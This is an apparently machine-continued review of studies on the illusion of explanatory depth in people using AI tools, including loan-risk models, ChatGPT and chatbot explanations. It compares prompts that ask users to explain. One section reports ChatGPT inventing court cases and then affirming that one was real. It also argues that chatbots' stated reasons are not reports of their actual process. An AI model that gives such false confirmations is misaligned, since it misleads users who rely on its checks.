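Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar asymmetry in medicine. People in their first study rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, explained the steps, and rated their understanding again. In early results from the study, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm.

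The two teams agree that explaining lowers ratings less for algorithms, but they disagree on whether it lowers them much at all. The wording may be part of the reason. Cadario and colleagues asked people how they *thought* the doctor or the algorithm went about it, which invites a plausible guess, and people who have made one may feel that they have explained something.

### Why people overrate their understanding of other people more

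Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that a judge does it in roughly the same way. They call this projection. People project less onto things that seem unlike them, so they are less likely to assume that an algorithm decides as they would.

To test this, the researchers changed how well people thought they could judge a prisoner's risk themselves. They told some participants that the task is easy and ordinary people are good at it, and others that it is very difficult and ordinary people are bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, and the second group rated theirs at 3.76. Their ratings for the algorithm were practically identical, at 3.96 and 3.99. Participants' ratings of their own ability to make the judgement also correlated more strongly with their rated understanding of the judge (0.76) than of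 the algorithm (0.48).

In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist, or from an algorithm. Those who wrote about the radiologist gave the radiologist an average rating of 3.25, compared with 4.17 among people who hadn't done the exercise. The exercise also cut the later drop in ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36, but it did not reduce the illusion about the algorithm.

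These experiments are good evidence that projection inflates people's sense that they understand human experts. They don't explain why participants rated their understanding of the algorithms at 3 or 4. The participants had learned nothing about how the algorithms worked, so even those ratings seem too high. People might project more onto a chatbot that talks like a person than onto an algorithm that scores scans, but neither team tested a chatbot.

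Asking users to explain only the AI's judgement could also shift their trust towards human judgement, even when that is less accurate. Bonezzi and colleagues report that people trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones because they have an illusion of understanding how other people decide. A lender who has just found that she can't explain the model's score may rely on a colleague's opinion instead, without noticing that she couldn't explain that either. If the model is more accurate than the colleague, her decision is likely to be worse. Asking her to explain both judgements would be fairer, although it would take longer.

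### What is left for a prompt to correct

If people already find algorithms opaque, they may have little overconfidence for an explanation prompt to remove. But both teams studied people who knew nothing about the algorithm, and Bonezzi and colleagues point out that the results may differ when people have explanations to read. Users who have just read an explanation probably need the prompt most.

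Cadario and colleagues found that brief explanations of how a medical algorithm works made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. In the early results, a short illustrated account of how an algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with a library of known cases raised people's average rating of their understanding from 4.50 to 5.92. A Google ad for a skin cancer app also drew about twice as many clicks when it mentioned that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles. The researchers welcome these results because they want more people to benefit from medical AI that often outperforms doctors. But a person who rates her understanding near 6 after seeing one diagram could easily be overconfident.

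In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that merely believing they could look up how an algorithm works gave people an illusory sense of understanding it, which could lead them to rely on its outputs without good reason. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. A "why this score?" button could therefore inflate a lender's confidence even if she never clicks on it, and asking her to explain the score would be an easy way to find out whether she had clicked.

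Reading explanations of a model may also make the prompt to explain it less effective. Bonezzi and colleagues' participants had nothing to draw on when they tried to explain an algorithm, so they were bound to run into gaps in their understanding. Chromik and colleagues' participants had just spent several minutes with the model's explanations and could fill 100 words with what they remembered, and those who took part online lost hardly any confidence. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but their results fit Wilson's finding that students who thought their explanations were more complete kept more of their confidence. A prompt for someone who has read an explanation probably needs to ask for something the explanation did not contain, such as what the model would predict for a slightly different applicant.

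### When ratings don't follow learning

All of these studies assume that people rate their own understanding by a fixed standard. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, give some reason to doubt that. They asked 43 people with no expertise in AI to consider an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency put it on hold in 2021 and never used it live. Thirty-one participants worked in eight groups, and twelve worked alone.

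Participants read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm and rated their understanding from 1 to 5. They then worked through 36 printed questions and answers about its data, calculations, use and purpose. Next, they answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal against the decision and which group the algorithm would put him in, with the sheets still in front of them. Then they rated their understanding again.

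After half an hour or more with the material, 20 of the 43 people gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. The average hardly moved, from 3.56 to 3.58. Yet participants often told the interviewer that they now understood the algorithm better. One who had rated her understanding as good both times said it was "much more informed now". Schmude and colleagues call this calibrating understanding, because people seem to judge what they know against how much there is to know. When they discover that the subject is bigger than they thought, they rate the same knowledge lower, or give the same rating despite knowing more.

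Individual participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only loosely. A nurse who worked alone lowered her rating from 4 to 2 but got three of Harald's four questions right. A social centre manager kept a rating of 5 and got two right. One job-seeker told her group that she was "too stupid" to solve a problem, and rated her understanding at 4 both before and after.

One group of staff from a training organisation tried to calculate Harald's score, couldn't work out how the weights fitted together, and settled for an estimate. Three of the four rated their understanding lower afterwards, one of them dropping from 5 to 2. This seems to fit the missing-steps account, although they had also read a lot of new material in the meantime. The exact weights were on a more detailed sheet, so they could have filled the gap.

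People who worked alone did better on the questions than the groups did, and several calculated Harald's exact score, which no group managed. But those who worked alone had more time for the questions, and eleven of the twelve had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups, so the result doesn't mean that discussing an algorithm with others is harmful.

Participants answered the questions only once, at the end, so we can't tell from this study how much anyone's tested understanding improved. Schmude and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their test performance but could make them feel they understood it less well. Another experiment with similar explanations found the opposite, which the researchers attributed to the difference in subject, since one experiment concerned university admissions and the other finance.

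This also makes Chromik and colleagues' results harder to interpret. An online participant who lowered her rating after seeing her results may have discovered that she had overrated herself, or she may have learned how complicated the model was and raised her standards. Either would make her more cautious. But if a tool's designers judge a prompt by whether it lowers users' ratings, they will count people who learned nothing and lost confidence as successes, along with people who found a real gap. A fairer trial would test users' predictions before and after they explain the model, and check whether their ratings move closer to their scores.

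## Asking users to explain a chatbot, or what a chatbot told them

A chatbot, unlike Chromik and colleagues' loan model, answers questions about almost anything, so a request to explain can mean two things. Someone who has asked a chatbot about interest rates and small firms could explain how it produced its answer, or she could explain the economics. She finds out that she doesn't understand the chatbot if she can't explain how it produced its answer, but if she can't explain the economics, she finds a gap in her economics and may still believe that she understands the chatbot.

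### What there is to explain about a chatbot

A general account of how a chatbot works can be fairly short. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a large language model first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which adjust each list using those of earlier tokens. It then uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next in the reply. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. Each run can use only what the model learned in training and the text it is given, although the application around the model can add to that text.

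Explaining why a chatbot gave one answer and not another is much harder. Researchers can test small parts of the process by copying a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, Lincroft and colleagues' software lets a user copy a state from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model then places the Colosseum in Paris, that state carried information about the city. But this result covers only one point in the model and one pair of sentences. A user who has to explain a chatbot's answer with no gaps will therefore always fail, and her failure shows an illusion of understanding only if she had claimed beforehand that she could do it.

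### Explaining how ChatGPT works

*ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024) reports the first experiment to look for the illusion with a chatbot. Elsayed and Verheyen collected their data in April and May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's public release. They wanted to know whether students who discovered that they didn't understand ChatGPT would become less willing to hand in its text as their own work. They reasoned that overconfident people take more risks, so students who think they understand ChatGPT may overlook its limitations.

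The 170 participants were high school and university students with an average age of 21, and none majored in computer science. They first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding from Rozenblit and Keil's training material. Then they rated how well they understood ChatGPT, how likely they were to submit ready-made ChatGPT text as part of an assignment, and how morally acceptable they found using such text.

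Next, 80 of the students explained how ChatGPT generates its responses. The prompt asked them to describe every step from first to last and how each causes the next, telling "as complete a story as you can, with no gaps". It also asked them to consider how ChatGPT selects, verifies and words its information. The other 90 read a warning adapted from one that a Dutch university had sent to its master's students. It said that handing in AI text is fraud, that the text may rest on unreliable or non-existent sources, and that detection software would probably catch it. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

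Students who wrote an explanation rated their understanding lower afterwards, while those who read the warning rated theirs higher, although the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that the students who read it may have thought the researchers expected them to understand more afterwards, or may have interpreted "understanding" loosely. The warning did contain real information about ChatGPT's behaviour, such as its tendency to cite sources that don't exist, so the rise may be partly justified. But on the scale the students had just learned, a high rating required knowing how ChatGPT works.

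The explanations suggest that many students did take "understanding" loosely. About 36 percent described how to use ChatGPT or what it can do, but not how it works. One student wrote, "I ask it questions and it answers me". Students who answer this way may stay confident because they never reach a step they can't explain. It would be harder to answer by describing the chat window if the prompt asked what happens between the question and the first word of the answer.

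### How far the drop can be trusted

Elsayed and Verheyen's study had no group that did a neutral task between the two ratings, like the copying groups in Meyers and colleagues' study. The warning can't serve as a baseline because it raised ratings, so comparing explainers with warning readers makes the effect of explaining look larger than it was. Looking at the explainers alone doesn't solve the problem, because some of their drop may have come from being asked for a rating twice.

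The researchers also excluded students who wrote nothing or gave empty answers, such as "I know how it works". This is understandable, since those students hadn't done the task, but excluding them may have exaggerated the drop, as the dropouts may have done in Meyers and colleagues' experiments.

The prompt's wording may also have misled people. It assumes that ChatGPT verifies its information, but the process Lincroft and colleagues describe has no step at which the model checks whether a statement is true. The researchers hoped students would notice this. A student who assumed there was such a step could have invented one and felt that her explanation was more complete.

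Despite these problems, the result agrees with what Chromik and colleagues saw in their moderated group, and it extends the finding to a system people use every day. The size of the illusion may have changed since then, because users have had years to become familiar with chatbots. If people mistake familiarity for understanding, their first ratings should be higher now than in 2023.

### Why students' plans stayed the same

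Neither group became less willing to hand in ChatGPT's text or changed its moral view of doing so. Elsayed and Verheyen also found that the students whose ratings of their understanding fell the most did not become less willing. Each extra point of change in understanding went with a change of −0.01 points in willingness, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is surprising at first, because before either task the students who thought they understood ChatGPT better were also more willing to submit its text (a correlation of 0.40). Most likely, students who use ChatGPT a lot come to feel that they understand it, but that feeling does not cause them to use it, so lowering it would not change the habit.

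Elsayed and Verheyen offer two other reasons: many explanations were too shallow to make anyone think about ChatGPT's limitations, and students may not care how it works as long as it saves them time. The second reason seems right to me for assignments. A student with an essay due at midnight needs to know whether the text is good enough and whether she will be caught, and neither depends much on how a language model picks its next word.

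The students' moral views were a better predictor of their willingness. Among those who read the warning, a one-point change in a student's moral approval tended to accompany a 0.82-point change in willingness in the same direction. Elsayed and Verheyen therefore advise universities to appeal to students' values. But their warning, which called the practice fraud, did not change the average moral rating, so the study gives little reason to expect such appeals to work.

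The study was also poorly suited to detecting a drop in willingness, because students' average willingness started at 2.90 out of 7, which left many of them little room to lower it. Students who started out more willing lowered their willingness more, and the researchers suggest that future studies focus on such students. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

The question also asked only about an intention to hand in unedited text, which few students will admit to and many never consider. A student could answer it the same way both times and still start checking ChatGPT's facts. The experiment found that doubt about how ChatGPT works did not change plans to cheat, but it did not show whether that doubt makes people better at spotting wrong answers.

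Some evidence suggests that actual knowledge of AI and felt understanding of it relate differently to use. Futurism reported on research in which 234 undergraduates said whether they would use AI to help write four papers. Those who scored lower on AI literacy were more willing, even though they worried more about the ethics of AI. Elsayed and Verheyen found the opposite for self-rated understanding. Both results are correlations from student samples, but together they suggest that a prompt that lowers users' ratings of their understanding without teaching them anything may not change how much they use AI.

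### Newer evidence on what people know about AI tools

More recent studies have compared people's confidence with their knowledge of AI tools, without asking for a written explanation. Lincroft and colleagues had 61 people with no formal background in AI spend a session with one of two teaching tools, either the researchers' own or the established Transformer Explainer. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text and rated their agreement with nine statements beginning "I could explain".

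| Tool | Number of people | Questions answered correctly | Average self-rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens | 32 | 57% | 3.45 |
| Transformer Explainer | 29 | 67% | 3.30 |

The group that rated itself slightly higher scored lower, but neither the difference in ratings nor the difference in scores was statistically reliable. Within each group, people who gave themselves higher ratings tended to know more (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52). But the ratings did not reliably show which topics a person had understood, and 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine. Such a user may know roughly how much she understands without knowing where the gaps are, which an explanation prompt is supposed to help her find. These participants had also just taken the test, which may already have made them more modest.

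People can also keep wrong ideas about a tool after it fails. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* describes creative workers whose confidence did not match their understanding of image generators. When a picture came out badly, several blamed the wording of their request and overlooked the model's limits and the randomness in its output. Chromik and colleagues' participants called the loan model illogical when it surprised them. These are opposite mistakes, but both let people keep their account of how the system works.

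Forward simulation also works as a test with language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a model would answer an altered version of a question. They predicted more accurately, and felt more confident, when they could read the model's explanation of its own answer. Without one, they tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the question. Participants only read explanations, so it is still unknown whether writing one would improve predictions about a chatbot.

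### Explaining what the chatbot said

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, studied the other task, in which people explain a subject after a chatbot has told them about it. Earlier experiments had found that searching the internet for explanations increases the illusion of explanatory depth, and Aslanov and Felmer tested whether using a chatbot does the same. Their 102 university students answered four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. ChatGPT-4.5 had written a detailed explanation for each question in advance. One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions and received these explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing their source, and a third group had nothing to read.

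Students then rated, from 1 to 7, how good an explanation they could give, wrote the explanation, and rated what they had written. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who only read the texts and 0.90 points more than among those who had read nothing. The 0.54-point difference is more interesting because both groups read the same words, but it is less certain (p = 0.03, with only about 34 people in each group).

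The chatbot group's explanations were shorter than those of the students who only read the texts. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, the preprint on the experiment, reports that they were also less accurate, according to human coders and automatic measures such as semantic similarity. This complicates the result, because a larger drop can come from a higher first rating or a lower second one, and the second rating was of the explanation itself. If students in the chatbot group wrote worse explanations and noticed, their ratings would have fallen further even if they had begun no more confident than the others.

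It is unclear why the chatbot group wrote worse explanations. They may have skimmed the answers, as people often do in a chat, or felt less need to remember something they could ask for again. The second possibility fits Sloman and Rabb's finding that people count knowledge they can get from others as their own. But unlike the other group, the chatbot group both asked for the text and knew that an AI had supplied it. Either difference could have affected their explanations, and adding a group that read the texts under the label "written by ChatGPT" would help separate the two. The chatbot's replies were also fixed, so the experiment didn't test what happens when students ask follow-up questions and get new answers.

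The experiment did not test whether students understood ChatGPT, because all four explanations were about the world. The lesson for designers is that a user who has just questioned a chatbot may need an explanation prompt more than someone who has read the same facts on a page.

Other studies support the point that learning from a chatbot can leave people knowing less than they think. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who learned about a topic from a language model ended up with shallower knowledge than those who used web search. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from HIIT, a Finnish research institute for information technology, describes two experiments with about 500 people. ChatGPT helped them do better on reasoning tasks, but they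 overestimated how well they had done. Neither set of studies shows that people misunderstood the AI.

### Explaining the answer back to the chatbot

In Aslanov and Felmer's experiment, writing an explanation exposed the overconfidence. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) used Meta's Llama 4 model to build a chatbot that asks for such explanations. After answering, it asked users what they had understood, commented on their explanation, and decided whether to ask again. This report calls this teach-back about the subject. Each of the 85 participants, mostly students, used either this version, a plain chatbot, a version that offered counterarguments, or one that gave hints.

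Participants learned a university-level concept, rated their understanding from 1 to 5, and answered an open question, which a researcher graded from 0 to 3. Those with the plain chatbot rated themselves at 4.65 and scored 1.90. Those who explained the concept back rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36. As percentages, the plain group's confidence was 91 and its score 63, while the explaining group's were 83 and 79. The conversion is rough, since a rating of 4 doesn't mean the participant expected to score 75 percent, but the gap between confidence and score was much larger in the plain group.

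Most of that difference comes from the explaining group's higher grades, which were no longer significantly higher after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). On a second task, a coin-weighing puzzle, only the version that gave hints showed a clear gain over the plain chatbot. The explaining group also got shorter answers than the plain group, plus quizzes and summaries, so we can't say how much of its better match between confidence and performance came from explaining.

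The timing of the request may matter too. In *Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), engineering and computer science students learned how wind turbines work from an 18-page document, a dialogue with a generative AI, or the same kind of dialogue after a short self-explanation task. The researchers tested whether the task would reduce students' illusion of knowledge and improve their results, but reported an "unexpected detrimental interaction" between the AI and self-explanation. Eleftheriou and colleagues asked users to explain after the chatbot had answered, when they had something to explain and a chance of being corrected. This difference in order may be one reason the results differed, but no one has tested it directly.

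### Confidence about other subjects

Using a chatbot can also change how well people think they can explain subjects they haven't asked it about. Two experiments for an undergraduate thesis, completed in spring 2026, involved 223 college students and 290 people recruited online. Half the participants were assigned to look up answers to questions with ChatGPT, and the rest thought about the answers without help. All of them then saw new, unrelated questions, and those who had used ChatGPT were less confident that they could explain the answers.

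This result is compatible with Aslanov and Felmer's, though it looks like the reverse. Their students rated how well they could explain things they had just read about, while the thesis participants rated how well they could explain things they hadn't. After using a chatbot to learn about zippers, someone can feel able to explain zippers but not other things.

It's also unclear whether ChatGPT lowered anyone's confidence. The comparison group spent the time working out answers on their own, which may have raised their confidence and produced the same difference. Participants did not write explanations that anyone could check, so we can't tell which group judged itself more accurately.

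*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* points to a third possibility, that confidence doesn't carry over at all. Participants became more confident on the task they were doing with AI advice, but they seemed to judge themselves in other contexts by what they already believed about their abilities. The advice also raised their confidence in the AI, which suggests that they gave it some of the credit.

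All of these ratings are about the user's own knowledge. A lender who has lost confidence in her knowledge of economics after using a chatbot may be more inclined to believe its answers, even though she knows no more about how it produces them.

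## What the prompt asks for: how the model works, why it decided, or why it is right

Chromik and colleagues asked people how the loan model works in general, and Elsayed and Verheyen asked the same about ChatGPT. A designer could also ask users why the model gave one particular score, or why that score is right. People need different knowledge to answer each of these questions, though they sound alike. Asking why a score is right may also make users more confident in it.

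### Four prompts for one loan decision

Suppose the lender again sees a 40 percent risk of default for an applicant with two late payments, a short credit history and a steady salary. Before the lender decides, the screen could show her any of these four prompts, each listed with an answer she might give.

| Prompt | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Describe step by step how the model gets from an applicant's details to a score. | "It looks at late payments, which raise the risk, and at salary and credit history, which can lower it. Then it combines them. I don't know how much each one counts, or whether a good salary makes up for late payments." |
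| Why did the model score this applicant as high as 40 percent? | "Mainly the two late payments. The short credit history added a bit and the salary took some off." |
| Why is 40 percent the right score? | "People who miss payments have usually run short of money, and he hasn't had credit long enough to prove he can manage it." |
| What would make 40 percent the wrong score? | "The late payments might not be his, or they might date from the month he changed banks. He may also have savings the model doesn't know about." |

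Only the first answer shows her what she doesn't know about the model. To give every step, she has to say how the details combine, and she finds that she can't. She can write the second answer correctly by reading the colours off the screen, even if she can't predict the next applicant's score.

In the third answer, she explains why people default and doesn't mention the model. She would have written the same thing if a colleague had given her the number. The fourth answer gives her things to check, such as whose late payments are on the file.

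The prompts also differ in how their answers can be checked. The lender can test a general account of the model by forward simulation, using the account to predict the model's scores for other applicants. An account of this one score is harder to test, but she can change a detail and see whether the score moves as she expects. Whether 40 percent is right is a question about the applicant, and neither repayment nor default would settle it, because about four in ten people with that score will default if the model is well calibrated. Reasons why the score might be wrong are often the easiest to check, because many concern facts in the file.

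### Explaining how a policy works and giving reasons for it

The best-known comparison of explaining a mechanism with giving reasons is a study of political views. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that people hold strong views on complicated policies partly because they think they understand them. In their first experiment, 198 Americans recruited online rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After each person explained how two of the policies work, average ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

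People's positions also became more moderate. The researchers measured how far each position lay from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their positions before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some may have toned down their second answer because they had just explained the policy badly, so the other 111 people stated their positions only after explaining. Their average was 1.19.

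In the second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Only those who explained became more moderate. Listing reasons slightly lowered ratings of understanding, mostly among people who couldn't think of any reason. People whose reason was simply a judgement of the policy, something like "it's a bad idea", became more extreme.

In the third experiment, 92 people could keep a 20-cent bonus, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against a policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had explained how the policy works were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

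Fernbach and colleagues think giving reasons has less effect because people can do it without knowing much. A reason can rest on a value, a general principle or something the person has heard, whereas an explanation of a mechanism has to connect the policy to its results. The lender's third answer rests on a general belief about people who miss payments, so she can give it without discovering gaps in her knowledge.

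Later studies have supported only part of this account. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications, with plans published before data collection. Two repeated the comparison of mechanisms with reasons, with 306 and 405 people, and the third repeated the donation experiment with 343. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their positions more moderate or reproduce the effect on support for their own side. These samples were about three to four times as large as the original ones, so I'd trust the replications more.

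Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) found in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* that people held more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words.

The finding that people become less sure they understand something when they try to explain it has held up, but replications have mostly failed to show that they then become less sure of their conclusions. Elsayed and Verheyen similarly found that students rated their understanding of ChatGPT lower but kept the same plans for using it. This matters for AI because a lender could admit that she doesn't know how the model works and still feel certain that the applicant is a bad risk.

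Explaining may also work better for some issues than others. In experiments published in 2022, explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding and made their views less extreme, but only on issues that people judge by their consequences. It did neither when a view rested on a protected value, a principle that someone won't trade for other benefits. Sydney Symposium's *The Cost of Conviction* describes related studies in which people who saw an issue in terms of sacred values were less willing to compromise.

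Some objections to AI models don't depend on knowing how the models work. A lender may think it wrong to charge people more for living in a poor district, whatever the default rates are. Asking her how the model uses addresses probably won't change her view, and there's no reason it should, so a designer shouldn't count the prompt as a failure if the lender still objects afterwards.

### When explaining makes people surer

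Asking the lender why 40 percent is right also risks making them more confident that it is. To answer, the lender has to suppose that the score is right and then look for what would account for it. The review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. According to the review, this happens because, while people treat a hypothesis as true, they see the problem in its terms, weigh the evidence in its favour and look for information that fits it, so they pay less attention to the alternatives. Tešić and Hahn describe the link between explaining something and believing it as a consistent finding.

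The belief can also outlast the evidence for it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford students the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, and their answers to a test of willingness to take risks. For half the students, the successful firefighter took risks, and for the rest he was cautious. Some students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. The researchers next told the students that the files were invented and the link assigned at random, then asked for their own views on how successful and unsuccessful firefighters really differ.

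The table shows one of three measures from the second experiment, which had ten students in each of its six groups. The measure is the percentage of risky answers students expected from successful firefighters on new test questions, minus the percentage they expected from unsuccessful ones. A negative number means they expected successful firefighters to be more cautious.

| What the students did | Files favoured risk-takers | Files favoured cautious firefighters | Gap |
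|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files and never learned that they were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the link, then learned that the files were invented | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Explained nothing and learned that the files were invented | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap in the last two rows would be close to zero if students had dropped the beliefs they took from the files. A little under half of it remained among students who had explained nothing, and more than four-fifths remained among those who had written an explanation. The groups were small, and on one of the three measures the extra effect of explaining was not reliable by itself. But students could describe the researchers' correction accurately, so misunderstanding it doesn't account for the result.

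Anderson and colleagues suggest that once someone has a causal story, it no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has reasoned that good firefighters must be willing to run into burning buildings still finds this convincing after learning that the files that prompted the idea were fake. In the first experiment, students who wrote a general cause held on to their beliefs more than those who restated what was in the two files. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was too weak to be reliable. The researchers also point out that keeping a belief isn't always irrational, since explaining it may remind people of good evidence they hadn't considered.

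The lender could do the same. Suppose she writes that the applicant must have run short of money, then learns that a clerical error put someone else's late payments on his file. She should drop the idea, but she may still see him as someone who struggles with money. This is an inference, since no one in these experiments was using an AI model. If it holds, it also affects teach-back, because a user who writes a mistaken explanation may already be attached to it by the time the correction comes.

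The same risk is probably smaller when the prompt asks how the model works. That prompt assumes only that the model produces scores, which is true, and the lender isn't arguing for any particular score. But a user who writes a tidy, mistaken account of the model may become more confident in that account.

### Asking what would make the score wrong

Psychologists call the remedy for this kind of bias "consider the opposite". Two 1984 experiments tested it, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased. Telling people to be fair does little if they already believe they are, but they can still follow an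 instruction to look for contrary evidence.

The remedy has also worked with numbers, which is closer to the lender's situation. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, such as a score of 40 percent on a screen, an effect called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts to list arguments against a number they had received, and found that the number then influenced them less. This suggests that the exercise can still help people with professional experience, though the number in that study did not come from an AI model trained on thousands of cases.

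Reducing the influence of an arbitrary number is always an improvement, but a model's score usually carries information, so a lender who lists arguments against every score may talk herself out of good ones. She can limit this by looking for arguments she can check. If she thinks "the late payments might not be his," she can look in the file and rule it out in a minute. "Models can be biased" is true of every score, so it gives her no reason to doubt this one.

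### When the stated reasons are not the model's reasons

So far, the lender's screen has shown explanations that other software calculated from the model's behaviour. A chatbot user often has only the chatbot's own explanation. If she asks why it advised against a loan, it will give a fluent answer. She could repeat that answer word for word when the screen prompts her to explain the advice, and still be wrong about why the chatbot gave that advice.

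Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its answer isn't a report on how it produced that answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text, just as it did for the original answer, with no record of the earlier calculation to consult. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one message may change the answer, but the explanation still doesn't describe how the model reached it. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

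His example is the New York lawyers who submitted a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The lawyer treated the second reply as a check on the first, although the same process of prediction produced both.

In the experiment described earlier, people predicted a model's answers better after reading its explanations, so the explanations contained some information about its behaviour. Sarkar's conclusion that models cannot explain themselves is too strong if it means that their explanations tell users nothing. A model may also write out its reasoning before it answers. That text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer, but it may not describe everything that did. A user should therefore treat a chatbot's stated reason as a guess about its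 behaviour, and test it. If the chatbot gives the late payments as its reason, she can delete them from the application, ask again in a new conversation and see whether the advice changes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

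| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People who read the model's reasoning accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and hardly any more wrong ones. The study doesn't list the percentages for wrong answers, but they can be calculated from its other figures. The researchers also write that explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers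 that were wrong. By that definition, the answer-only group had the highest false trust, at 47.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for people who saw both sides.

The group that saw both sides was the only one to accept clearly fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group while also accepting more right ones. This fits with "consider the opposite", but the evidence is weak. Each group had 25 people and made about 200 judgements, so a gap of six or seven points in correct judgements could easily be chance. The participants read the arguments against the answer rather than writing them. Writing them may work better because people have to think harder, or it may work less well because someone who can't solve the problem may not find a good objection.

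Participants rated the written reasoning and its summary as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model reached its answer. Sarkar would say these low ratings were justified, though they are surprising if we assume that written reasoning shows what happens inside the model.

### What an accurate explanation leaves out

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead people who draw conclusions beyond what it conveys. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 people before Xuan led the interviews about credit-card scores. Participants saw four kinds of explanation of simple models. For each kind, they judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and another about something it left open.

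Two of the four kinds of explanation apply directly to loans. A ranking of details by importance shows which ones mattered most. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would produce a different result, such as "with one late payment instead of two, the model would have approved this loan". People understood the ranking better than the counterfactual, but they also read more into it that wasn't there. Someone who easily sees that late payments rank first may assume she also knows what would happen with one fewer. People who recognised that an explanation left a question unanswered were less confident than those who wrongly thought it answered the question.

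A prompt that asks why the model scored an applicant high can miss a lender's misunderstanding. She can correctly repeat everything the chart's ranking shows and feel that she has passed a test, because the prompt doesn't ask about the unstated assumptions she adds to it. A better prompt would ask, "What would the score be with one late payment, and can you tell from the chart?" The second question matters because many charts don't contain the answer to the first.

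### Which wording suits which aim

There seems to be no published experiment that compares these four wordings on users of the same AI model, so any advice about choosing between them is partly guesswork.

The best prompt for showing users how little they know about a model asks them to explain, step by step, how it works. Prompts of this kind had mixed results in studies by Chromik and colleagues and by Elsayed and Verheyen. For a chatbot, the prompt should ask about the general process inside the model, not about one answer or how people use the chatbot.

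Asking someone why the model gave a particular score is useful for checking that she has read the screen correctly, for example before she tells an applicant why she refused him. It probably won't reveal much overconfidence in her understanding of the model. It reveals even less with a chatbot, because the user can only repeat the chatbot's stated reasons. A designer would do better to have her change her question to the chatbot and see whether the answer changes.

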